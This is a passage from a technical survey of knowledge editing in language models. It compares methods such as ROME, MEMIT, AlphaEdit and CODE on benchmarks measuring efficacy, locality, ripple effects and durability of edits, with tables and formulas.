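Suppose δ = (1, 0) and δ′ = (0, 1). The midway direction is the diagonal, so δ″ = (0.5, 0.5). Ignoring the limit on entries, z = h + (1.05, −0.05). The subtraction moves the hidden state 0.05 away from the original answer and 0.05 further towards the new one, so part of any improvement may come from a stronger push towards the new answer.

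The improvements were small. The table shows results after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with CoME | 99.4% | 91.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 94.9% | 90.5% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT with CoME | 95.7% | 91.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3, PMET | 90.5% | 79.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3, PMET with CoME | 92.4% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

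Raising α improved efficacy and generalization further but lowered locality. None of these tests uses a context that tends to bring the original answer back, so the scores do not show whether CoME makes that answer harder to recover. Jung and colleagues note that removal can be undesirable when the original answer used to be true, as with Messi's former club.

*Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs* (Ngugi, 2025) separates the two steps completely. The experiment trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to name Google instead of Meta AI as the developer of PyTorch, a software library. It used IA3, a fine-tuning method that learns to scale the network's internal signals up or down. The first stage trained the model to answer "I am not sure who developed PyTorch," and the second trained it to answer "Google."

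Afterwards, the model gave the new answer 98.5 percent of the time and avoided the original one 96 percent of the time. Training it directly on "Google" with IA3 removed the original answer but never produced the new one. This is strange, because fine-tuning easily replaced answers in other studies, and it may reflect the training settings. The test questions seem to be the same 20 wordings used in training, each asked ten times, so the high scores are weak evidence of generalization.

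The side effects were large for a single edit. The model answered only 72 percent of 100 unrelated questions correctly, compared with about 40 percent after direct training. Ngugi found that the first stage did not erase the original fact, since the model could still recall it when a user confirmed it, and calls this "soft forgetting".

### Explaining why the fact changed

A model can also contradict an edit without prompting from the user. One model, edited to say that cricket was invented in Australia, began, "Cricket was created in Australia", then explained that the game was actually created in England. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (May 2026) calls this self-refutation and measures it with another language model as judge. A response counts if it asserts the new answer, later explicitly denies it, and does not return to it at the end.

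Some questions are meant to provoke a contradiction by offering both the old and new answers as options and asking the model to discuss the subject as well as choose. An edit counts as self-refuting if any response to its questions is self-refuting, so the rate depends partly on how many questions are asked about each edit. The rate excludes edits for which the model never gave the new answer to a direct question.

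The paper first tested unedited models by forcing each response to begin with the new answer. Qwen2.5 went on to contradict that answer for 95.6 percent of the facts. When the prompt included an invented news story explaining how the fact had changed, the rate fell to 6.6 percent. The paper takes the first figure as proof that inserting an isolated fact is bound to cause conflict, but an unedited model can be expected to correct a false sentence because its weights haven't changed. In most cases, models contradicted the new answer far less often after real edits, which suggests that the edits change more than the first few words of an answer.

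The paper's own method, CODE, trains a model to answer as if it had read the news story. The teacher is the unedited model with the story in its prompt, and the student is a copy that sees only the question. The student first trains on selected answers from the teacher. It then writes its own answers, and for each answer *y* the procedure minimizes

Σⱼ D(P_T(· | s, q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ‖ P_S(· | q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁))

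where *s* is the story, *q* is the question, and *D* again measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The distillation method described earlier used ready-made continuations of a definition. Here the student practises on its own text, where it might otherwise start to contradict itself.

The table gives self-refutation rates after edits that introduced false facts. Each range covers three sets of edits from the MQuAKE benchmark. AdaLoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, and CaKE is an editing method that uses additional practice questions.

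| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 45–58% | 29–42% |
| MEMIT | 24–41% | 27–34% |
| AlphaEdit | 29–38% | 31–45% |
| WISE | 19–31% | 50–85% |
| CODE | 7–12% | 4–6% |
| CaKE | 14–15% | 29–45% |
| CODE with additional practice questions | 2–6% | 2–4% |

The paper's headline figure of 1.8 percent is its best single result, from Qwen2.5 with the additional questions, though CODE's advantage is still large without them. The story seems to matter, since leaving it out of both stages raised self-refutation in Qwen2.5 from 5.8 to 54.4 percent. But a low rate is not enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the first stage in Llama 3.1, self-refutation fell to 0.9 percent, but the model gave the right facts only 11 percent of the time.

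On real changes from the same benchmark, CODE's rate was 0.5 percent in both models. This is weaker evidence about overwriting, because the unedited models already answered more than half of the multi-step questions about these changes correctly, so many of the edits probably had no old answer to replace.

An explanation also presents the original answer as something that used to be true, which removal does not. For real updates, a developer could use an actual news report instead of an invented story. The method is slow: a single edit took 569 seconds on one consumer graphics card, though a batch of 90 took 55 seconds per edit. The paper also warns that the method could help someone plant misinformation, because it makes false facts more convincing.

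### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular task after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026, first released in November 2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested whether edits survive this fine-tuning. They edited several models, fine-tuned them on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits, and then tested the edits again. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small tables of numbers that are added to them.

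The table gives success rates for zsRE edits.

| Model and method | 100 edits, before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning | 10,000 edits, before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% | 97% | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% | 63% | 20% | 63% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% | 62% | 26% | 22% |
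| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% | 49% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% | 84% | 46% | 24% |

The share of edits that survive further training varies across models and editing methods. Full fine-tuning hardly affected 100 edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama 2. An unedited GPT-J already scores about 26 percent on zsRE, so scores near 20 percent probably mean that few if any edits remain. Edits made with AlphaEdit usually lost more than those made with MEMIT. After 1,000 edits and training with a variant of LoRA, MEND's score fell by 18 or 19 points in each of four models, including Llama 3.1.

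Cheng and colleagues offer an incomplete explanation of why AlphaEdit's edits are fragile. They suggest that the edits lie in directions that existing knowledge does not use, so later training can alter them without affecting that knowledge. But as shown earlier, an ordinary training step changes a layer's output only for inputs that overlap with the training text, so it should not affect unused directions. LoRA can affect them because one of its added tables starts with random numbers. However, AlphaEdit also lost many of its edits under full fine-tuning in two of the models, so changes in other layers, or overlap with the new training text, must matter as well.

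When a model loses an edit, it does not always return to its original answer. In one case, an edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Cheng and colleagues found that the answer that replaced the edited one was often a more common word of the same kind. Edits tended to survive when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano".

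Some failed edits started working after fine-tuning, so the overall success rate can hide how many successful edits were lost. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning undid 18 percent of the successful edits, but the success rate fell by only 3 percentage points.

Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning did not protect the edits. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, success fell to 60 percent after training only the other layers and to 58 percent after training only the edited layers. An edit depends on later layers to turn the changed signal into an answer, so it can fail even if the weights it changed stay the same. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all layers removes fewer edits, but the all-layer scores in this comparison match those they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, a different model. Their main results for Llama 2 are 52 percent after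 training with LoRA and 57 percent with its variant, about the same as after training only some of the layers.

### Whether edits survive later edits

Sequential editing puts earlier edits at risk too, because each new edit changes weights that the earlier ones rely on. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) tracked the norm (overall size) of an edited weight matrix in Llama 2. With ROME, the norm rose from 117 to 143 after 50 edits and to 269 after 100. With MEMIT, it was only 122 after 100 edits but reached 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000.

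From these figures, ROME appears to start failing in Llama 2 within about 100 edits, and MEMIT somewhere between 100 and 500. Large weights alone do not prove that the earlier edits are gone, but both methods also did badly in the test of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 described earlier. The limits differ between models, since MEMIT still worked well in GPT-J after 2,000 edits. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's success after 10,000 edits, before any fine-tuning, ranged from 62 percent in GPT-2 XL to 90 percent in GPT-J.

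Li and Chu attribute much of the damage to unnecessary parts of each change, which interfere with other edits. In a test with 500 MEMIT edits, they kept only 20 percent of the numbers in each weight change and set the rest to zero. This did not harm the edits overall and could improve them. Their method, AdaEdit, splits each change into simpler patterns, keeps the strongest, and removes the less important numbers before adding the result to the weights. They report that it outperforms existing methods over long series of edits.

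An average score over all edits can hide the loss of the early ones. A test of how long edits last should therefore score the earliest edits separately after the last edit has been made, as CulturalBind does for visual concepts.

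## Testing which other facts changed and which stayed the same

After an edit, some of a network's other answers should change and the rest should stay the same. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes too, and probably the country he lives in, but his mother does not. Someone has to decide which answers belong in each group before any test can begin.

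Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, state both requirements formally. Let Q⁺ contain the questions whose answers should change and Q⁻ the questions whose answers should stay. P and P′ are the network's predictions before and after the edit, T is the desired predictions, and *d* measures the distance between two sets of predictions. A good edit satisfies

d(P′(· | q), T(· | q)) ≤ η for every q in Q⁺

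d(P′(· | q), P(· | q)) ≤ ε for every q in Q⁻

where η and ε are small tolerances. The first condition covers propagation as well as the edit itself, and the second is locality. The definition leaves open which questions go in which set, and the wording of a question can decide it. If Lyon became the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower would still stand in Paris, so "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" belongs in Q⁻. "Is the Eiffel Tower in the French capital?" belongs in Q⁺, because the answer changes from yes to no.

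### Sampling the answers that should stay

Nobody can check every answer a network gives, so each test of locality takes a sample.

| Sample | Example after Messi's move | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other subjects with the same original answer | The club of another Paris Saint-Germain player | Damage to other facts about Messi; players who really are at Inter Miami |
| Other relations of the same subject | Messi's mother | Damage to facts about other people |
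| Unrelated subjects | The population of Poland | Damage close to the edit |
| General benchmarks | Exam questions in chemistry | Which facts the network lost, and small local losses |

The usual locality score, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, write it, is the share of sampled questions for which the most probable answer stays the same:

locality = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₐ P′(a | qᵢ) = argmaxₐ P(a | qᵢ)]

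Some tests compare the edited network's answers with its answers before the edit, so a mistake that stays the same counts as a success. Other tests compare the edited network's answers with the truth. These may make an old mistake look like a loss caused by the edit, unless the tester also reports the score from before the edit.

The choice of which facts to test can affect the result more than the formula used to score them. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of zsRE's randomly chosen facts correctly before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after edits with seven methods. Fine-tuning lowered the score by one point on this test, compared with 38 points on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects. One reason is that the network already got about three quarters of the zsRE questions wrong before editing, so those questions could not show a loss.

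### The neighbourhood score and the combined score

CounterFact's neighbourhood score (NS) uses subjects that share the edit's original answer. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one neighbour is the philosopher Montesquieu, whose language is still French. For *M* such prompts,

NS = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[P′(oⱼ | pⱼ) > P′(oⱼ\* | pⱼ)]

where pⱼ is a prompt about a neighbour, oⱼ is the original answer ("French") and oⱼ\* is the edit's new answer ("English").

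Meng and colleagues combine this with the efficacy score (ES) and the paraphrase score (PS) by taking the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

The three scores are combined with a harmonic mean rather than an ordinary average because a low value for any one of them pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Fine-tuned GPT-J, for example, scored 100 percent on efficacy, 96.6 on rewordings and 10.3 on neighbours. The ordinary average of these scores is a respectable 69, but the harmonic mean is 25.5, barely above the 23.6 of the network before any edit.

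ROME's combined score for GPT-J was 91.5 out of 100. The practical maximum is about 94, because even the unedited network rates the right answer as more likely for only 83 percent of neighbourhood prompts. The combined score also doesn't show why a method did poorly. Constrained fine-tuning, for example, scored 68.7 because it failed on reworded prompts, although its locality was about as good as ROME's.

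### Putting the edit in the prompt

Neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. ROME and MEMIT act mainly at the subject's name, so these prompts test the network where the edit is least active. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", an error that neighbourhood prompts miss. Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican".

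The stricter benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the neighbourhood score for GPT-J after single edits.

| Method | Plain prompt | Edit placed in front |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
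| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also does worse on the new prompts, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the fair baseline is its score of 63 percent in the same column. ROME scores 30 points lower than that, MEMIT 23 and constrained fine-tuning 9, whereas on plain prompts none of them is more than 4 points below the unedited model. Constrained fine-tuning has the smallest drop, but it also changes the model less in general, since its edits carry over to only about half of rewordings.

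Like the efficacy score, the neighbourhood score compares only two answers. Suppose that for Montesquieu the probability of "French" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, "English" stays at 0.1, and all other answers together rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The score doesn't change, since "French" still beats "English". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore add the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the edit:

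NKL = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

where *w* runs over all possible next tokens. In the example, treating the other answers as one option, it is about 0.21. In GPT-J, placing the edit in front raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only by about 60 percent for constrained fine-tuning. The published values are all below 0.00002, which would mean that the predictions hardly changed. That cannot be right for ROME, which turned the original answer's average lead of 11 percentage points into a deficit of 12. The calculation may have divided by the size of the vocabulary, so it is safer to rely on the ratios.

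### Six kinds of related fact

RippleEdits tests propagation and locality together, using facts at most two steps from the edit. The table applies the benchmark's six criteria to an edit that gives the musician Prince a brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession, among others |
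| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, among others |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, among others |
| Preservation | Which sibling of Prince is not Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test locality, and the other four test propagation. To separate the two, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on which. Changing who someone's mother is, for example, affects who their siblings, aunts and uncles are. Relations not on the list should stay the same.

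Testers can reasonably disagree about which facts belong on such lists. In the benchmark's own example, an edit gives Prince a brother, Carminowe, and Prince's mother is expected to stay the same. But under one of the logical rules, siblings have the same mother, so a tester who applied it here would expect Prince's mother to change to Carminowe's. The rule may not apply, because Carminowe could be a half-brother.

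The benchmark includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, so any relation specificity score below 100 percent is a drop in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-2 XL over the three parts of the benchmark.

| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Compositionality I | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Compositionality II | 14% | 38% | 39% |
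| Relation specificity | 34% | 38% | 39% |

After a single edit, GPT-2 XL failed on more than 60 percent of the other facts it had known about the same subject. CounterFact did not reveal this problem for ROME, which lowered the model's neighbourhood score by less than 3 points. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since RippleEdits requires the model to write the answer, while CounterFact only compares two probabilities. The gap is also consistent with ROME's design, which uses only a single short prompt to protect the subject's other facts.

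The design also helps explain the low scores on compositionality II. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never contains the name "Prince", so the network may not produce the key that ROME edited when it processes the question.

Weight edits averaged between 38 and 66 percent across all models and all three parts of the benchmark. Subject aliasing, on which every method scored at least 86.8 percent, raised these averages. Popular subjects were harder when the test required inferring other facts from the edit. On logical generalization, ROME scored 54 percent in GPT-J for randomly drawn subjects but 6 percent for popular ones, which have more connected facts to update.

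Putting the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and by 29 points in the first LLaMA, with seven billion. GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 percent with this method, but scored only 31 to 33 percent on logical generalization in two of the three parts, largely because it declined to answer about half of such questions. Prompt-based failures were also milder. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of each method in LLaMA and found that the model had declined to answer in 71 percent of the prompt-based cases and 45 percent of the ROME cases. The ROME failures were about twice as likely to involve a wrong object or unrelated text.

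The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and RippleEdits omits facts more than two steps away from the edited one. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that editing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but the benchmark does not check this.

### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether an edit carries through longer chains of facts. For example, after an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. Each question links two, three or four facts from Wikidata, at least one of them edited. A language model wrote three versions of every question, and the edited model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

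A wrong final answer does not show which step failed, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately. If a model answers the edited step correctly 90 percent of the time and the unedited step 60 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it should get about 54 percent of the two-step questions right. A score of 50 percent would be little evidence about its ability to combine facts, but a score of 10 percent would suggest that the model fails to use the edit.

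*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also found serious errors in MQuAKE's answer key and traced them to several causes. The most common was contamination between test cases. For example, one case changes the citizenship of the actor Kamal Haasan to American, while another, supposedly unedited, depends on his real citizenship. A model that applies the edit correctly is marked wrong on the second case. When 100 of the 3,000 cases in the most popular version were edited, 2,013 others contained a fact that some edit had changed. When all 3,000 were edited, 998 conflicted with one another.

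Other questions left out a step. One was supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions asked about Mohler's own religion. In the same set, 672 cases were missing information in this way.

Most studies had avoided the first type of contamination by testing only edited cases. Zhong, Lu and colleagues object that a method can then score well by applying edits everywhere, even if it gets the far more numerous unchanged facts wrong. Their corrected benchmark tests both edited and unedited cases. For methods that keep edits outside the weights, it temporarily removes any edit that conflicts with the question being tested. This is not possible for changes to the weights, so the benchmark tests weight-editing methods on a separate set without such conflicts.

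The corrections widened the gap between MeLLo and GWalk, two methods that store edits outside the model and retrieve them when answering a question. With 1,000 cases edited in Vicuna, an older seven-billion-weight model, MeLLo's score stayed at about 14 percent, while GWalk's rose from 36 to 57 percent. GWalk splits a question into relations and looks up each step in a graph of edited facts. If it finds no edit for a step, the model answers from its own knowledge. The flawed questions had hidden much of GWalk's advantage, because a wrong answer key lowers scores most for methods that follow the edits accurately.

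### Training on the facts that should stay

If a method damages unchanged facts, one remedy is to include such facts in the training. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tested this in September 2026 with a method called SYNAPSE. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋), with a loss whose main part is

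−log σ(β log[P′(y₊ | q) / P(y₊ | q)] − β log[P′(y₋ | q) / P(y₋ | q)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the original model.

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues made 100 counterfactual edits to Llama 3.1. For edited facts, the training data marked the false new answer as preferred over the true one. For facts that should stay the same, a program generated pairs that marked the true answer as preferred. The table gives accuracy on the corrected MQuAKE.

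| Training | Edited questions used in training | New questions that depend on the edits | Questions that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 54% |
| Edited facts only | 73% | 76% | 10% |
| Unchanged facts only | 1% | 3% | 59% |
| Both | 85% | 77% | 52% |

The training in the second row succeeded in making the edits, but accuracy on the questions that should not change fell from 54 to 10 percent. A test of the edits alone would have missed this drop. Every pair in that training rewarded a false answer over a true one, so the model may have learned to give false answers in general. Adding pairs about unchanged facts prevented nearly all of the loss and also improved the edits.

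The 52 percent is still hard to interpret because the unedited model got almost half of these questions wrong. The edits could have corrected some of those mistakes and made a similar number of right answers wrong, leaving the total almost unchanged. Comparing individual answers before and after the edits would show whether this happened.

Zheng and colleagues also report that SYNAPSE beat GWalk by more than 40 points on the new questions, but the two methods were probably scored on different questions. The GWalk figures for another model are identical to those of Zhong, Lu and colleagues, whose scores on this group of questions with 100 edits include 11, 22 and 33 percent. Those scores match one, two and three right answers out of nine, so the group probably had only nine questions, and SYNAPSE's score of 77 percent is impossible with nine questions. On questions whose answers should not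 change, GWalk scored higher, at 67 percent.

### New answers that intrude

An edit can make a model give the new answer to other questions about the same subject. For instance, after an edit changes the basketball player Luka Dončić's team to the Lakers, a model asked who he plays with may say "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate. The EVOKE benchmark, from *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), treats this as overfitting to the new answer. It tests for it with questions that share a subject or relation with the edit but have a different correct answer.

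One edit changes Houston's twin city from Aberdeen to Prague. The model should still complete "Houston is located in" with "Texas", and it should now say that Houston's twin city is in the Czech Republic. In another task, similar to CounterFact+, the prompt first states that Houston's twin city is Prague, then asks for the twin city of Regensburg, which is still Aberdeen.

Two of EVOKE's scores measure the intrusion directly. The first is the average probability of the new answer on these questions, where it is wrong. The second is the share of questions for which the correct answer *r* is more probable than the new answer *o\**:

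(1/N) Σᵢ 1[P′(rᵢ | qᵢ) > P′(oᵢ\* | qᵢ)]

These scores distinguish intrusion from ordinary ignorance. If a model places Houston in Ohio, it is wrong, but it has not replaced the correct answer with the edited one. The results are harder to interpret when the correct answer is related to the edited one. An edit that raised the probability of every word associated with Prague could also raise that of "Czech Republic", just as the Louvre edit did for "Vatican", and the model would then pass without having followed the chain of facts.

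*REACT* reduces intrusion by changing the model's hidden states only when a classifier judges the edit relevant. On EVOKE, it gave the new answer a lower probability than the methods it was compared with. But it also gave the correct answers only moderate probabilities, which the paper presents as deliberate caution. A model that became less certain of everything would produce a similar pattern, so low intrusion is a good result only if the correct answer stays probable. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) still uses EVOKE's tasks.

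Intrusion also creates a problem when one subject needs several edits. ROME computes the same key for Messi whether the edit concerns his club or his birthplace. The second edit must set a new output for that key, so it replaces the output that the first edit installed, and nothing in the formula protects the first fact. MEMIT can insert both at once, but then two identical keys have different targets. If r₁ and r₂ are the changes in output that the two edits need, and the old keys carry little weight, the best fit is

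ΔWk = (r₁ + r₂) / 2

When two edits share a subject, each fact gets about half of the update it needs, mixed with half of the update for the other. This follows from the equations, but real networks may tolerate it to some extent. CounterFact will rarely expose the problem because very few of its subjects have more than one edit (its 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects).

### Losses in general ability

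An edit can also cause damage unrelated to the edited subject. Meng and colleagues checked the text that edited models write, using an entropy score that falls when the text repeats the same two- and three-word sequences. Fine-tuning GPT-J on a single edit lowered this score from 622 to 388, while ROME left it at 620. The fine-tuned model still scored 100 percent on efficacy, so it could give the new answer even though its writing had become highly repetitive.

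General benchmarks test abilities that the edits did not target. Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 a set of 542 facts about invented events in the 2030s, then gave it four standard tests.

| Test | Before | After training on the new facts | With general training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 33% | 27% | 31% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 44% | 40% | 44% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74% | 77% | 79% |
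| IFBench (following instructions) | 23% | 14% | 25% |

Mixing in general data undid most of the loss in Llama and helped the other two models in the study, though OLMo 3 still lost more than 3 points on MMLU-Pro. The largest remaining losses on that test were in mathematics, computer science and chemistry, which have little to do with the invented elections and typhoons. The training data contained little technical material, so the model may have lost abilities that the training did not exercise.

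Such losses can grow with the number of edits. Earlier experiments showed that a long series of ROME or MEMIT edits can enlarge the weights until the network fails on nearly everything. Luo and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with between 1 and 10,000 training examples, measuring performance in the edited subject area and in unrelated areas of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They report that editing improved answers in the edited area but worsened them in the others, especially in mid-sized models.

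The paper's evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. With ten examples, AlphaEdit raised Llama 3's score on the edited area to exactly that level. Score differences in this range may reflect a model's preference for one option over another. The paper also contradicts itself on where edits spread too far, naming broad concepts in one place and more specific facts in another.

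A general benchmark is also poor at detecting small losses. An edit could ruin a hundred facts about French writers without affecting any question in the benchmark. A stable score shows that the network still works, but it can't replace tests of facts closely related to the edited one.

### Locality for an injection

The neighbourhood score as written does not apply to an injection, because an injection replaces no existing answer that other subjects could share. The tester has to choose neighbours by their similarity to the new fact or concept instead.

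When the new fact joins a list, the other members should stay. RippleEdits has a criterion for this, but only about one such question for every two edits. It also accepts any one of the remaining members as a correct answer, so a model that forgot all but one of Prince's other siblings could still pass. A stricter test would ask for the whole list before and after the change. If L and L′ are the two lists, the share of members that the model kept is

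|L ∩ L′| / |L|

When the new item is a concept, the main risk is that the model will apply its name to similar things. A model that has learned to recognize the nadaswaram should not start calling oboes by that name. The test therefore needs photographs of other wind instruments, and the score is the share that the model calls a nadaswaram after training minus the share it called one before. Photographs of unrelated things are too easy, just as random facts are in zsRE. For new people and places, the test should also include real ones with similar names, because teaching invented cities caused mistakes about real cities with similar names.

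Learning new facts can also make a model too willing to answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote 258 questions that a model should decline because they ask about details and events absent from its training, such as the exact temperature during an invented hurricane. Llama 3.1 declined 81 percent of them before it learned the 542 new facts and 69 percent afterwards, even though two in five of the training pairs rewarded declining. When general data was mixed into the training, it declined 83 percent. General data helped OLMo 3 much less. It declined 77 percent before training, 63 percent after training without general data, and 66 percent after training with it. Gemma 3 declined more often than before after both kinds of training.

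## Overwriting and teaching compared under the same conditions

Most studies test either editing, which replaces an answer the network already gives, or injection, which teaches it something new, but not both. Their results are hard to compare because the models, facts and tests all differ. A few experiments make both kinds of change under the same conditions. They suggest that replacing an established answer is harder than teaching a new one, but their results differ on how much damage replacement does. In one set of experiments, contradicting a few facts destroyed most of a small network's unrelated knowledge. Others found a small difference in damage between the two kinds of change, or side effects that mostly disappeared with better training data.

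### Why an existing answer should matter

A rough calculation shows why replacing an answer could take more training. Suppose a network gives the new answer a probability of 0.001 in two cases. In the first, it has no firm answer and its best guess has a probability of 0.05. In the second, it holds the original answer with a probability of 0.99. The fine-tuning loss starts out the same, since it depends only on the new answer. But the network chooses between answers by their scores, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. To draw level, the new answer has to make up

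ln(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ 3.9 in the first case, and ln(0.99 / 0.001) ≈ 6.9 in the second.

An existing answer can also increase the damage. In the layer with three-number keys from the discussion of ROME, an existing subject at (1, 0, 0) scores 1 for Paris and 0 for Rome. The edit is meant to send the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) to Rome. Because the two keys overlap, the existing subject receives 0.6 of the change.

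| | Score of the edited key before | Change at the edited key | Existing subject afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Paris 0.6, Rome 0 | Paris −0.6, Rome +1 | Paris 0.64, Rome 0.60 |
| Overwrite | Paris 1, Rome 0 | Paris −1, Rome +1 | Paris 0.40, Rome 0.60 |

In the first row, the layer has learned nothing about the edited key, which scores 0.6 for Paris only because it resembles the existing subject. In the second row, the overwrite, the layer has also learned Paris for that key, so the third weight for Paris is 0.5 instead of 0. The key, the request and the formula are the same in both rows, but only the overwrite changes the existing subject's answer to Rome. It has to reduce the edited key's score for Paris by more, which also lowers the existing subject's score for Paris.

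The same formula implies that damage grows with the distance between the layer's current output and the new one, so a new answer similar to the original should do less harm. Without overlap, neither kind of change would affect the existing subject. The calculation therefore predicts a moderate difference between overwriting and injection, mainly for subjects similar to the edited one.

### Two thousand tracked facts

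Clemente and colleagues found a much larger difference. They worked mostly with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, and repeated parts of the study with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 facts from CounterFact. To test injection, they then trained it on 1,000 more facts. To test overwriting, they did the same and then added a third round of training on statements that contradicted those 1,000 facts. In both tests, they measured damage by the model's accuracy on the original 2,000 facts, which did not appear in the later rounds.

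The design ensures that each overwrite replaces a fact the model had already learned. *Cognitive Aware Incremental Knowledge Update of Large Language Models* (Clemente, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, describes training the model on the true facts until it got all of them right. Without this training, GPT-J held the true answer for only about 8 percent of sampled CounterFact edits. It is less certain that the injected facts were new to the models. They seem to be other true statements from CounterFact, so the larger models may have already learned some of them, though GPT-2 small had learned very few.

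After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, GPT-2 small still answered about 93 percent of the tracked questions correctly. Clemente and colleagues then tried to protect the rest by restricting which neurons could change. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a table of weights produces, and GPT-2 small has about 83,000 of them in the tables they tracked. For each neuron *n*, they added up its gradients during the earlier training:

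Hₙ = Σₜ Ĝₙ(t)

where Ĝₙ(t) is the gradient at step *t*, standardized within its layer. They call neurons with the lowest totals "plastic" and those with the highest totals "stubborn". During later training, they set the gradient to zero for every neuron outside the chosen group. When only plastic neurons could change, accuracy on the tracked facts stayed above 98 percent, even with 20,000 neurons. Randomly chosen neurons did about as well.

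The drawback of this protection was that plastic neurons learned poorly. Clemente found that about 4,000 stubborn neurons could learn the new facts as well as the whole network did, but it took about 20,000 plastic neurons to do the same.

Contradictory facts had a very different effect. The table shows results for GPT-2 small. "Learned" is the share of contradictory facts that the model gave afterwards, and "kept" is the model's accuracy on the tracked facts. "Relevant" neurons are those with the largest gradients for the contradictory facts.

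| What could change | 10 facts, learned | Kept | 100 facts, learned | Kept | 1,000 facts, learned | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 11% | 100% | 24% | 99% | 18% |
| 8,000 relevant neurons | 99% | 60% | 97% | 54% | 100% | 20% |
| 8,000 stubborn neurons | 97% | 62% | 94% | 53% | 100% | 20% |
| 8,000 plastic neurons | 2% | 91% | 6% | 43% | 28% | 22% |
| ROME | 24% | 89% | 30% | 43% | 16% | 15% |
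| MEMIT | 0% | 96% | 0% | 98% | 20% | 61% |

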